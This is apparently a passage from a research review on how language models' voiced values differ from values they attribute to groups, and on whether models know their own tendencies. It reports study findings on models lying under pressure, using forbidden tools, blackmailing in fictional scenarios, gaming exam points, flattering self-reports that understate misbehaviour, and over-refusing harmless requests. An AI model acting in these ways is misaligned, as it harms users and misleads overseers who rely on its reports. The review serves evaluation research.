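The models might also have remembered the survey, which appeared in early 2024, before training reportedly ended for three of the four. Powdthavee and Geiger tested this by changing the information in the prompts. Swapping country names made little difference, but reversing the willingness figures significantly increased the errors of every model except Claude. The models therefore seem to have relied mostly on the figures in the prompts. The test can't show how Claude made fairly good estimates from country names alone. All four models were less accurate for poorer countries and those where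 fewer people use the internet.

### Where simulation works better

Defenders of silicon sampling can point to experiments, where the model has to predict how a treatment changes people's answers. Ku and colleagues cite research in which the effects GPT-4 simulated for 70 preregistered experiments correlated at 0.91 with the real ones. Experiments suit models because the result is a difference between two conditions. If a model makes everyone half a point too generous, subtracting one condition from the other removes the error.

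*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes less favourable results from 156 studies in psychology and management. Models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

Researchers can also improve simulations by giving the model more than demographics. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and simulated each one. The simulations reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. That figure is hard to interpret without a simple baseline, such as predicting the average answer for everyone. When Ahn and colleagues calculated a similar score on a different dataset, this baseline scored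 93% and a language model scored 89%.

Ku and colleagues provide clearer evidence that models can use information about a person. They gave three models each respondent's answers to 28 questions from a 2024 survey of Taiwanese voters, and the models predicted that person's answers to 14 others. The best model, Qwen3.5 27B, was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer and 47.0% for a regression on demographics. A random forest trained on about 960 other respondents reached 58.3%. The prompts also included the real distribution of answers to each question, so Qwen's advantage over the most common answer is the best measure of how much it gained from information about the person.

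Success varied greatly by topic. The models averaged 67% on which party would best improve welfare, an opinion closely tied to party loyalty. They averaged 23% on whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, while the random forest reached 56%. Ku and colleagues suspect that the models gave cautious answers because the subject is sensitive.

Fine-tuning on human responses helps most with matching the variety of responses in a population. Huang and colleagues trained two models on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour. The models' match with whole populations improved by 46% to 63%, and their predictions of individuals improved by 4% to 12%. The test data were separate from the training data but came from the same kinds of sources, so the improvement might be smaller on an unfamiliar survey.

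Ahn and colleagues found signs that a model can learn to produce realistic variety while assigning the answers to the wrong people. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's earlier survey answers raised the spread of its predictions in new studies from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but made it worse at predicting both the average answer to each question and individuals' question-specific deviations. Another fine-tuned model accounted for 7.6% of the variance in people's deviations in studies it had trained on, but only 0.7% in new ones.

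### What would count as validation

Hullman and colleagues base their standards on how a researcher intends to use the simulated answers. In exploratory work, such as finding confusing questions or choosing which experiment to run, rough agreement with people may be enough because a human study will follow. In confirmatory work, where the simulated answers are themselves the evidence, agreement on earlier questions is not enough. Replacing people outright then requires two conditions:

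- *No training leakage.* The model must not have trained on the questions used to validate it or on similar ones to which the researcher wants to generalise. Otherwise it may do well on old questions by remembering the results and fail on new ones. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, so this is hard to check.
- *No distortion of the quantity of interest.* The model's errors must not change the average, difference or trend that the researcher wants to estimate. Accuracy alone doesn't guarantee this. In one simulation that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but the estimate based on its labels was off by about 30%.

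The second condition is especially hard to meet when comparing groups. Suppose a model's answers are half a point too low for Democrats and half a point too high for Republicans. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the overall average will be right, but the difference between the parties will be off by one point. Exaggeration of this kind is common in attributed answers, so a good match with the whole population is weak evidence that the answers for each group are accurate.

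Hullman and colleagues recommend *statistical calibration* for confirmatory work. A researcher surveys some real people, has the model predict their answers, and also has it predict the answers of many more people from the same population. One version estimates the population's average as

H − λ(M₁ − M₂)

where H is the average human answer, M₁ is the model's average prediction for those same people, and M₂ is its average prediction for the larger group. The weight λ determines how much the model counts, and the researcher sets it to make the estimate as precise as possible.

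For example, suppose 200 people average 3.0, and the model predicts an average of 3.4 for them and 3.5 for 10,000 others. With λ at 1, the estimate is 3.0 − (3.4 − 3.5) = 3.1. The model's average is 0.4 too high for the people surveyed, but this error affects both of its averages and cancels out, leaving only the predicted difference of 0.1 between the groups. If the model's predictions are useless, λ will be close to 0 and the estimate will depend almost entirely on the human answers.

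So far, the benefit has been small. In one study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. The method also needs enough human answers to measure the model's errors reliably, and a researcher who has that many may not need the model. It therefore can't validate simulated answers for groups nobody has surveyed, such as people in the past, though proponents often cite such groups as a reason to use silicon sampling.

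## What does the gap say about a model's picture of itself?

The gap between voiced and attributed values can reveal something about a model's values only if its voiced answers describe the model. Some plainly don't, such as GPT-4o's rating of friends as very important in its life. Others can be tested. For example, if a model rates honesty as very important, researchers can pressure it to lie and count how often it does. Such tests look for a *self-model*, which is information a model has about its own dispositions rather than those of AI systems in general.

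### Self-reports and behaviour

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, tested 24 models for altruism. The models rated themselves on a 15-item questionnaire, and their average rating was 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is 77.5% of the way up the scale. Each model also made 17 choices between a selfish option and a generous one, such as keeping $100 or donating all of it. The models made the generous choice 65.6% of the time. In a pilot version that included a balanced third option, every model chose that option every time. Andric compared each model's self-rating, as a percentage of the scale, with its percentage of generous choices. By this measure, 18 of the 24 overestimated their altruism by more than five percentage points.

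The two percentages measure different things. A rating of 5 out of 7 converts to 67%, but a model that gives it hasn't predicted that it will choose the generous option two times in three. The prompts also told the model that it was advising a friend. One scenario asked whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and a model that tells a friend to wait may be cautious rather than selfish. Comparing models with one another avoids the problem of units, because it only tests whether models with higher ratings make more generous choices. That correlation was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.66, so the true relationship could be anything from absent to fairly strong.

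Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, also measured behaviour through advice. They collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had ten models choose among four possible actions, each expressing a different Schwartz value. The models also completed Schwartz's questionnaire. Across the ten values, questionnaire scores and choices correlated at only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people who did both tasks.

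This is weak evidence that the questionnaire misdescribes the models. All ten made almost identical choices (every pair correlated at 0.99 or higher), and their average choices matched people's just as closely. This agreement suggests that the situations largely determined the choices. For example, someone who asks how to repair a marriage rarely needs advice on gaining power over others, whatever the adviser values.

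*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* examines habits on which chatbots differ, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The 25 models rated themselves on 300 items, which the study reduced to five traits. Each model also replied five times to 20 ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 replies. The correlation between self-ratings and human ratings was 0.09 on average and highest for verbosity, at 0.40. For guardedness, which covers caution and readiness to refuse, it was −0.14, even though human ratings were more reliable for this trait than for any other. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

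With 25 models and 20 prompts, the study could have missed a moderate relationship for any one trait. But the models' self-descriptions also depended on the form of the question. Some items gave the model a statement to rate, while others offered four possible responses to a scenario. The two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders on the same habits (an average correlation of −0.07).

### Asking about AI in general

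Even an accurate self-report may not come from self-knowledge. Suppose a model correctly predicts that it will give in to a mistaken user more often on law than on arithmetic. The prediction may draw on knowledge of itself or on knowledge of how chatbots in general behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) separated these explanations with a *generic-AI question*, which asks for the same prediction about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has self-knowledge, its answer about itself should match its behaviour better than its answer about AI agents in general.

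Their nine evaluations covered a wide range of behaviour. Six measured how often a model:

- gave up a correct answer when a user objected
- chose a wrong exam answer because it carried more points
- treated applicants for jobs or loans differently because of their demographics
- used a forbidden tool under pressure
- lied under pressure
- blackmailed someone, leaked secrets or let someone die in a fictional scenario

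Two more placed the model on a simulated airline help desk and counted how often it broke the airline's rules and how often it passed a customer to a human. The ninth measured accuracy on knowledge questions. The twelve entries came from nine models, because Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each appeared both with and without reasoning.

Each evaluation had several conditions. In the evaluation of giving in to users, each condition was an academic subject, and the measured rate was the share of its correct answers that the model abandoned. The model predicted the rate for each condition, and its score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates. If a model abandons 10% of its correct answers in arithmetic, 30% in history and 50% in law, predictions of 5%, 15% and 25% score a perfect 1, although they are half the true rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject,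 which scores 0.

The table gives the average correlations.

| What the model received | Asked about itself | Asked about AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Showing the test items helped, but asking about the model itself did not. With the items shown, the estimated difference between the two questions was −0.03 (confidence interval −0.10 to 0.03), so any advantage is small. Blandfort and Pawar also asked how often the model would put one value ahead of another in the situation described, which is closer to a voiced value. The answers had a correlation of 0.09 with behaviour.

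They then checked whose behaviour the answers matched. When models saw the items, their predictions about themselves correlated with their own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. The average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated with a model's behaviour at 0.35, but that comparison is less fair because averaging cancels out individual errors. Models also showed no advantage in using their own records. When a model saw its measured rates for some conditions, its predictions for the rest correlated with its behaviour at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 with the same record.

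Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave and apply it to themselves. Training text contains plenty of material for this theory, and nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for keeping track of its own habits. The theory is only moderately accurate. The average measured behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour at 0.53, much better than any of the model's statements about itself or about AI did.

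The generic question's lead when models had only a description (0.16 against 0.04) seems to come from how the descriptions were worded, so it doesn't show that models understand AI in general better than themselves. In a follow-up with six smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions so that they no longer addressed the model as "you", and the lead vanished (0.07 for the model itself and 0.06 for AI in general). The original wording seems to have prompted models to state a policy when asked about themselves. In the same follow-up, 72% of the models' answers about themselves were exactly 0, compared with 49% of those about AI in general. "I would never do that" is a natural reply to "would you?", but it doesn't indicate which situations are riskier.

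One result resembles the projection psychologists find in people. Blandfort and Pawar showed models the knowledge questions and asked them to predict how another, named model would do. The predictions fit the predicting model's own results (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model partly works through a question as it reads it, and that this attempt affects its predictions about any model. These figures come from the data they used for tuning. On new conditions, models had almost no advantage in predicting their own accuracy, so the effect may be fragile.

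### A flattering shift

Correlations don't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall. The next table shows how far the average prediction was from the measured rate when models had only a description. A value of −0.10 means the average prediction was ten percentage points too low.

| Behaviour | Asked about itself | Asked about AI in general |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a mistaken user | −0.08 | +0.05 |
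| Choosing wrong answers for points | −0.02 | +0.31 |
| Breaking the airline's rules | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Using a forbidden tool | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| Lying under pressure | −0.34 | −0.19 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| Answering knowledge questions correctly | −0.08 | −0.15 |

On the six harmful behaviours, models' predictions about themselves were 0.15 lower on average than their predictions about AI in general. With the test items shown, the difference was 0.09. Models don't simply give lower numbers when a question is about them, because on knowledge questions, where a high rate is to their credit, they gave higher ones. The shift resembles the social desirability bias that models show when they answer for other people. (Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after they had seen the results.)

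These figures can be compared in the same way as the voiced-attributed gap, with the measured rate replacing the survey answer and AI systems as the group. As before, the size of the gap is a poor guide to accuracy. For the forbidden tool, the two predictions were about six points apart, but both were far too low. For choosing wrong answers to earn points, they were 32 points apart, and the one about the model itself was nearly right. A model that predicts better behavior from itself than from AI systems in general can therefore be right about itself. Across all nine evaluations, asking about AI systems in general reduced the average understatement from −0.19 to −0.07, but individual predictions were no closer to the truth, missing by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.25 for predictions about the model itself.

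The shift may come from avoiding accusations against any particular system rather than from favouritism towards the self. When six models predicted one another's use of the forbidden tool, they all predicted a rate of practically zero for every model. A question about "AI agents in general" lets them predict bad behaviour without accusing a particular system.

If models describe their values in the same way as they describe their behaviour, the values they voice as their own are largely attributions too. When a model rates religion as unimportant for itself and very important for Egyptians, it may be comparing a flattering idea of an AI assistant with its idea of an Egyptian. This is an extrapolation, because Blandfort and Pawar measured behaviour rather than opinions about religion. If correct, it would explain why models from different companies voice such similar values.

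### Where the test has little power

A model can show distinctive self-knowledge only where its behaviour is distinctive. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of a model's behaviour is its own with the formula

model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average of the other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that random noise in the measurements would allow. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 1 − (0.6/0.9)² = 0.56. The estimated share was about 0.04 for knowledge questions and 0.10 for choosing wrong answers for points. Almost everything a model could know about itself in these evaluations is also true of other models, so a failure to find self-knowledge there means little.

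The share was much larger on the airline evaluations, but those had only seven conditions per model in the final test. With so few, random predictions would have a correlation with the results of at least 0.4, positive or negative, over a third of the time. The model also had to forecast a long conversation from only its opening. The discrimination evaluation was a better test, with 33 conditions and large differences between models. There, the question about the model and the question about AI in general both scored 0.26. But Blandfort and Pawar had to discard five of the twelve entries because the measured rates were too noisy.

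The study did find a small trace of something beyond shared knowledge. Even after it accounted for the average behaviour of other models, predictions made with the test items carried some information about discrimination (a correlation of 0.15) and about giving in to users (0.21). This could be self-knowledge, or the model may be using something in the items that the other models' average behaviour doesn't reflect.

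The scoring also leaves out models that behaved well throughout. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 never blackmailed anyone, leaked secrets or let anyone die in the scenarios, so there were no differences between conditions to predict. Blandfort and Pawar dropped nine such combinations of model and evaluation. "I would never do that" was correct in those cases, at least within the test, but the average errors in the table exclude them. The reported understatement therefore applies only to models that sometimes misbehaved.

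The study found no clear evidence that more capable models know themselves better. On the four evaluations that suited every entry, self-reports from the three frontier models scored only 0.02 higher than those from smaller models. The confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

### Guessing two thirds of the average

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) uses a game to look for self-awareness in language models. Every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If the others all reason this way and pick 33, the best guess is 22. The next steps are 15 and 10, and players who expect everyone to continue this reasoning indefinitely should pick 0.

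Kim had 28 models play 50 times against each of three kinds of opponent, described in the prompt as humans, "other AI models" or "AI models like you". For 21 models, the typical guess was 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. Kim treats this ability to distinguish opponents as self-awareness, and concludes that models consider themselves more rational than other AIs, and other AIs more rational than humans.

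A simpler explanation is that the models expected different opponents to play differently. A model that expects people to average 30 should guess 20, and one that expects AIs to choose 0 should guess 0. Neither guess requires the model to know that it is an AI. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) found in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* that people make the same adjustment. Their 72 students guessed 29 on average against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The students can't have guessed lower against the chatbots because they recognised themselves in them. Those who chose 0 against the chatbots often said they expected the chatbots to reason well.

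The models' expectations were also reasonable. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of such experiments, reports that language models play closer to 0 than people do. Lower guesses against AIs may therefore show only that models attribute different behaviour to humans and AI systems, and do so with some accuracy.

Only the comparison between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" could isolate a model's picture of itself. Among the 21 models, the median difference between these guesses was 0 and the mean was 1.15 points, compared with a mean difference of 15.64 points between guesses against humans and guesses against other AIs. The difference was small but fairly consistent, with 20 of the 21 models guessing lower on average against AIs like themselves. But "like you" also implies to a capable model that its opponents are capable, while "other AI models" could include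 weak ones. If a model took its opponents for exact copies of itself, it would have no reason to guess lower, since identical players tie whatever number they choose.

Kim's way of classifying models makes the ranking look more consistent than it was. Kim counted a model as self-aware only if its typical guess was no higher against AIs like itself than against other AIs. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite typically guessed 15 against humans, 3 against other AIs and 15 against AIs like itself, so Kim classed it as lacking self-awareness. The ranking therefore describes models that Kim selected partly because they fitted it. Twelve of these 21 models also had typical guesses of 0 against both kinds of AI, which left almost no room for a difference between the two.

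Researchers could test the simpler explanation by asking each model, in a separate conversation, to predict the average number its opponents would choose. If the model's guesses are about two thirds of its predictions, its beliefs about opponents are enough to explain those guesses.

### When the model's identity changes

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* used a more direct method, changing which model the tested model took itself to be. In the main task, a model saw a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and wrote one of two names beside each. On ChatGPT's public website, GPT-4o gave its own name to the pleasant words and Gemini's to the unpleasant ones 98% of the time.

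The preference disappeared when the researchers used the developer interface, where the model isn't given its name. GPT-4o then favoured its own name on 53% of the words, close to chance. It seemed unable to identify itself, and answered Claude 2.0 when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was. The figure rose to 94% when they added a line saying it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less completely. It favoured its own name over GPT's 99% of the time under its true identity and 56% when told it was ChatGPT. The preference also moved to Kingo, a model the researchers had invented.

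The identity a model was assigned also slightly affected its advice. The researchers asked models to rate job candidates who had praised one model or another, and products that ran on one of them. GPT-4o rated a piece of security software 5.74 out of 7 when it ran on GPT and 5.62 when it ran on Gemini. When GPT-4o was assigned Gemini's identity, it rated the GPT version 5.60 and the Gemini version 5.88. In 20 of 24 such comparisons, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option that matched their assigned identity.

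The simplest explanation is that a model told "You are ChatGPT" plays a character who likes ChatGPT. The researchers reject this because instructions to be neutral barely weakened the effect, but a model could be playing a ChatGPT that tries to be fair and fails. A stronger argument against it is that GPT-4o and Gemini linked words like "me" and "myself" with pleasant words even without an assigned identity. But people also tend to associate themselves with good things, and a model could have learned this from their writing.

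On either explanation, one sentence can redirect the preference, so it contains little information about the model. Blandfort and Pawar's results fit this pattern, because asking about "you" made predictions more flattering but no better at showing where the model would misbehave.

### Evidence of introspection

The strongest evidence of self-knowledge in language models concerns their internal states at a given moment. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted a concept in a model's internal activity and tested whether the model could detect it. For the concept "all caps", he recorded the activity while the model read a text in capital letters and subtracted the activity for a control text. Then, in an unrelated conversation, he told the model that he might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activity.

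In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported this before the concept had influenced anything it wrote, so it couldn't have worked this out by reading its own words. At the best injection strength and location, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They were the most capable models in the study but are now well behind the frontier, so current models may do better.

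A second experiment tested whether a model could distinguish its own words from words inserted into its reply. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked about it. The model described the word as an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier internal activity, the model described the word as intentional. The model apparently used its earlier internal state to judge whether it had intended the word.

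These experiments are more convincing than questionnaires because the researcher changes the model's internal state and can see whether its report changes too. A model couldn't work out which concept somebody had just planted from a general theory of AI assistants. Lindsey stresses that models usually failed, that only the detection and the name of the concept can be verified, and that other details in the replies may be made up.

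Critics dispute how much the successes show. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that the models may only detect that something is unusual, without monitoring their internal states as such. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) partly answers this objection. The study left the visible text unchanged and varied where in the text it disturbed the model's activity. It found internal components that influence whether a model reports a disturbance and others that influence which position it names, so at least some reports reflect more than the detection of something unusual.

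Other apparent introspection is easier to explain away. A model that reports its own temperature, or randomness setting, could be guessing from the text it wrote, as any reader could. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which models generally reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the setting was.

Other research tests whether models can predict their own replies. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. The second model had the same kind of evidence, so the first may have had access to information the records don't contain. Results from other tasks are less encouraging.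 When models judged whether sentences were grammatical, for example, a model's judgements matched the probabilities it assigned to those sentences no better than other models' judgements did.

Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training to see whether it would help models describe their general tendencies. They trained models to predict features of their own reply to a single prompt, such as its second word. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common answer. But the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. Training models on measured rates of their own behaviour improved some narrow predictions, but it also changed how they behaved, so a trained model could partly be describing how it behaved before training.

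Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain this. When a model is about to reply to a prompt, its internal activity already contains information about that reply, and training can teach the model to report it. But a tendency, such as how often the model gives in to users on law questions, emerges only over many separate conversations, so the model's activity at any one moment may not contain information about it. The same would apply to a value like honesty if that means how often a model tells the truth when lying would be easier.

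Some evidence suggests that models can also describe their tendencies. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that models trained to follow an unstated policy can sometimes describe it. This is closer to knowing one's own values than noticing a planted concept is. But researchers had recently trained these policies into the models, and the paper notes that such apparent self-knowledge may not require access to internal states.

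Developers could try to train models to describe themselves accurately, but a report may be correct without depending on what it describes. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training on correct reports taught models to give the right answer without using the internal signal they were supposed to report. The problem went away when the researchers altered that signal during training, so that a model had to use it to keep its reports correct. The equivalent for a value would be to change how often a model lies and see whether its account of its own honesty changes too.

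## Could the gap serve as an evaluation signal?

The voiced-attributed gap would be useful to developers if it revealed a fault they couldn't observe more directly. If the group has been surveyed, they can calculate the attribution error from the survey and don't need the gap. Similarly, a model's account of its own honesty adds little once researchers have measured how often it lies. The gap is most useful when such data are missing, but developers would first have to test it against existing data to know whether they can trust it.

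### Asking people about other people

Survey researchers have long compared what people say about themselves with what they say about others. In *indirect questioning*, they ask respondents what other people think or do, to learn what respondents won't admit about themselves. The American Marketing Association's *Proven and New Survey Techniques to Obtain Sensitive Information from Consumers* explains that people project their own behaviour and beliefs onto others, so their answers about others partly describe themselves. *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning* (Fisher, 1993) tested the method in three studies. Indirect questions reduced social desirability bias on topics where respondents were under social pressure, and made no significant difference on neutral topics.

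The difference can be large. Faunalytics' *Direct Versus Indirect Questioning* summarises a survey of American households in which 15.6% said low meat prices mattered more than the well-being of farm animals, while 67.5% said the average American thinks so. The summary attributes the difference to social desirability bias, which would mean people care less about farm animals than they say.

But respondents may care about animals themselves and sincerely believe that most people don't. In the climate survey of 125 countries, people greatly underestimated how many of their compatriots were willing to pay. Psychologists treat that as a mistake about other people, not as evidence that respondents exaggerated their own willingness. The same pattern could therefore mean either that people overstate their own values or that they misjudge other people's, and deciding which requires outside evidence,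 such as what people buy.

The two meat figures also measure different things. The 15.6% is the share of people who hold an opinion, and the 67.5% is the share who attribute it to the average person. If everyone knew that 55% of Americans put price first, everyone could truthfully say that the average American does, and the indirect figure would be 100%. So the 67.5% isn't a corrected estimate of how many people put price first.

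Indirect questioning depends on respondents projecting their own answers onto others, and the evidence that language models do this with groups is weak. The values a model attributes to Americans may reflect its training text much more than the values it would act on.

### Stories about pictures

Projective tests use the same idea more loosely. In the Thematic Apperception Test, which dates from the 1930s, a psychologist shows someone an ambiguous picture and asks for a story about it, including what the characters think and feel. The theory is that storytellers give the characters some of their own fears and wishes.

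Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026), in *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*, gave seven of the pictures to 15 models. Each model wrote 63 stories, three for each picture under each of three wordings of the instructions. Four models then rated the stories from 1 to 7 on eight scales that clinicians use, where higher scores mean more mature functioning. Average scores were above 6 for understanding why people act as they do and for a coherent sense of self. They were lowest, between 4.92 and 5.54, for self-esteem, moral commitment and handling aggression. The paper concludes that models "consistently fail to perceive and regulate aggression".

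To check the ratings, the researchers had the judges score 90 expert-rated stories from the test's scoring guidelines. The judges were off by about 0.6 points on average, and their rankings of the stories correlated with the human experts' at 0.60 to 0.68. This is evidence that the judges can apply the scoring rules to stories written by people. It doesn't validate the scores as measurements of the models that wrote the new stories, because nobody compared those scores with the models' behavior. One could test whether models with low aggression scores behave more aggressively in simulated conflicts.

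Without such a test, other explanations are possible. Dzega and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the models avoided hostile themes or were unable to write about them well. Newer models also scored higher than older ones within most families, which may only mean that they write better stories. In people, two of the eight scales correlate with intelligence. The check on the judges is weakest for the themes that matter most, because the researchers dropped two further stories, about physical intimacy and possible violence, that some models refused to rate. All four judges were also among the 15 models tested. One of them, GPT-5, had the highest score, 6.7, but two others, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got only middling scores, so the judges didn't simply reward their own work.

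### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring method that uses people's own answers together with their predictions about others. He called it the *Bayesian truth serum*. Each respondent answers a question and predicts what share of people will choose each option. The respondent's score is

ln(f/g) + α[f₁ ln(p₁/f₁) + f₂ ln(p₂/f₂) + …]

Here f is the share of people who gave the same answer as the respondent, and g is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that answer. f₁ and f₂ are the actual shares for each option, p₁ and p₂ are the respondent's predictions of those shares, and α is a positive weight. The part before the brackets is the *information score*, which is high when an answer is more common than people predicted. The rest is the *prediction score*, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

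Suppose 100 employees say whether they have ever called in sick when they were well. Thirty say yes and predict that 40% of people will say yes. Seventy say no and predict 15%. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 20%, but 30% actually say yes, so "yes" is surprisingly common. With α at 1, the scores are as follows.

| | Said yes | Said no |
|---|---|---|
| Information score | 0.40 | −0.09 |
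| Prediction score | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Total | 0.38 | −0.16 |

The scoring rewards honesty because people's own opinions are evidence about everyone else's. In the earlier example of the urn with unknown contents, every mix of blue and red chips is equally likely, so a player who draws a blue chip should estimate that two thirds are blue. She should then expect two thirds of the other players to have drawn blue and to estimate 67% blue, and the rest to have drawn red and to estimate 33%. The average of those estimates is 56%, so she expects blue to be more common than the others predict. A player who draws red expects the same of red. If the others are honest, each player therefore expects to score best by reporting the chip they drew. The proof uses logarithms and a large number of players, but the idea is the same.

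The method has had some success with people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes questionnaires in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented items, and people paid according to their scores claimed to recognise fewer of them.

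A hundred answers from one language model can't replace answers from a hundred people. The model's answers differ only by chance and draw on the same knowledge, so a "yes" doesn't reflect evidence that the other samples lacked. A sample that answers "yes" therefore has no better basis for predicting that "yes" is common than one that answers "no".

The scoring also stops rewarding honesty when one model supplies every answer. With α at 1, the scores of all respondents add up to zero. In the example, the thirty employees who said yes gain 11.3 points in total, and the seventy who said no lose 11.3. One person can gain at another's expense, but a model that supplies every answer gets a total of zero whatever answers it gives.

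Having the model predict people's answers instead of its own doesn't solve the problem. The model in the earlier example, which chose tea 95 times out of 100 and estimated 70% for people, would get an information score of 0.31 for tea just by repeating itself. Using many different models as respondents would help a little, but these models learn from much of the same text. The eleven models that Galarnyk and colleagues tested agreed with one another more than the human annotators did.

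### Detecting stereotypes

The gap could reveal stereotypes only if it were largest where the model's attributed answers are most exaggerated. So far there is little evidence of this. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked for forecasts, GPT-5.4 had a larger average gap than Claude or Gemini but a smaller attribution error. Three averages are too few to be conclusive, but the same data could be used to compare the gap with the error on each question.

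Some of the gap reflects real differences between the Assistant's values and those of the groups it describes. An evaluation that treated the gap as a warning sign would therefore flag accurate descriptions of anyone who differs from the Assistant, and it would pass a model that attributed its own tolerant opinions to everyone.

For places without surveys, researchers could adapt the idea of invented brand names into a better check by asking a model about the values of a nationality that doesn't exist. If the model attributes strong and consistent values to it, they can't come from knowledge of its people, so the name or the form of the question must have prompted them. This would show how readily the model stereotypes, but not whether its answers about Egyptians are wrong.

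### Detecting suppressed knowledge

The useful comparison for evaluation is between what a model says when playing a member of a group and what it says about the group's average member. A difference should indicate that the model has an accurate answer that training stops it from giving in character.

This use has better support, since Zahraei and colleagues found that asking about the average person reduced refusals and improved accuracy on sensitive questions. They could also move the refusal rate anywhere from 0% to 100% by strengthening or weakening a pattern of internal activity in models that is linked to refusal. When they removed the pattern, the model gave the answers it had been about to give. This intervention provides stronger evidence than rewording a question, because the question stays the same.

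The gap gives a false alarm when the model refuses to speak as a Libyan and then guesses what Libyans think. The guess looks like knowledge the model had withheld, but it may be a stereotype about the region. Researchers can check whether the model's answers match the real differences between countries. They can also use Fisher's comparison with neutral topics, on which the model should have little to withhold.

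### Detecting flattering self-reports

For the gap to measure flattery, a model's self-report would have to understate its misbehaviour more when the model predicts much better behaviour from itself than from AI systems in general. The averages published by Blandfort and Pawar don't show this. Across their six harmful behaviours, the difference between the two predictions correlates with the understatement at about −0.5, so behaviours with bigger differences tended to have more accurate self-reports. With only six averages, that correlation could be due to chance, but it doesn't support using the gap as a measure of flattery.

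The gap would also flag the wrong models. If a model never blackmails anyone and correctly says so, its self-description will still look flattering compared with its prediction for AI in general. A model that predicts good behaviour from every AI system won't be flagged, however badly it behaves.

Other ways of asking may be more useful. Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations would produce more of a behaviour, so the models didn't have to state an incriminating rate. These answers correlated with behaviour at 0.22, compared with 0.04 for direct self-reports. They also tried a version of the *list experiment*, a survey technique in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them without saying which. Half the respondents get a list with one sensitive statement added, and the difference in average counts estimates the share of people it applies to. This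 revealed nothing in the cases where direct questions to models had failed. The models don't seem to have been withholding accurate answers that they would have given under deniability, though deniability may not affect how a model answers.

### Tracking changes between versions

The gap is most promising for comparing two versions of a model, because many sources of error stay the same. The survey answer H is identical for both versions, so any change in the attributed answer is also a change in the attribution error, even if the survey is flawed. A change in the gap would be a useful signal only if it predicted a change that matters to users, such as more exaggerated portrayals of a group.

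The gap alone is not a reliable evaluation signal. Suppose one version of a model voices a 6 and attributes a 3 to Egyptians, and the next voices an 8 and still attributes a 3. The gap has grown from 3 to 5, although the model's answer about Egyptians hasn't changed. Someone tracking only the gap would report a worsening stereotype when the developer had only changed the Assistant's opinions. Developers should therefore track the two answers separately. They could start with versions saved during training, since tests of these versions have already shown that refusals can rise steeply while accuracy holds steady.

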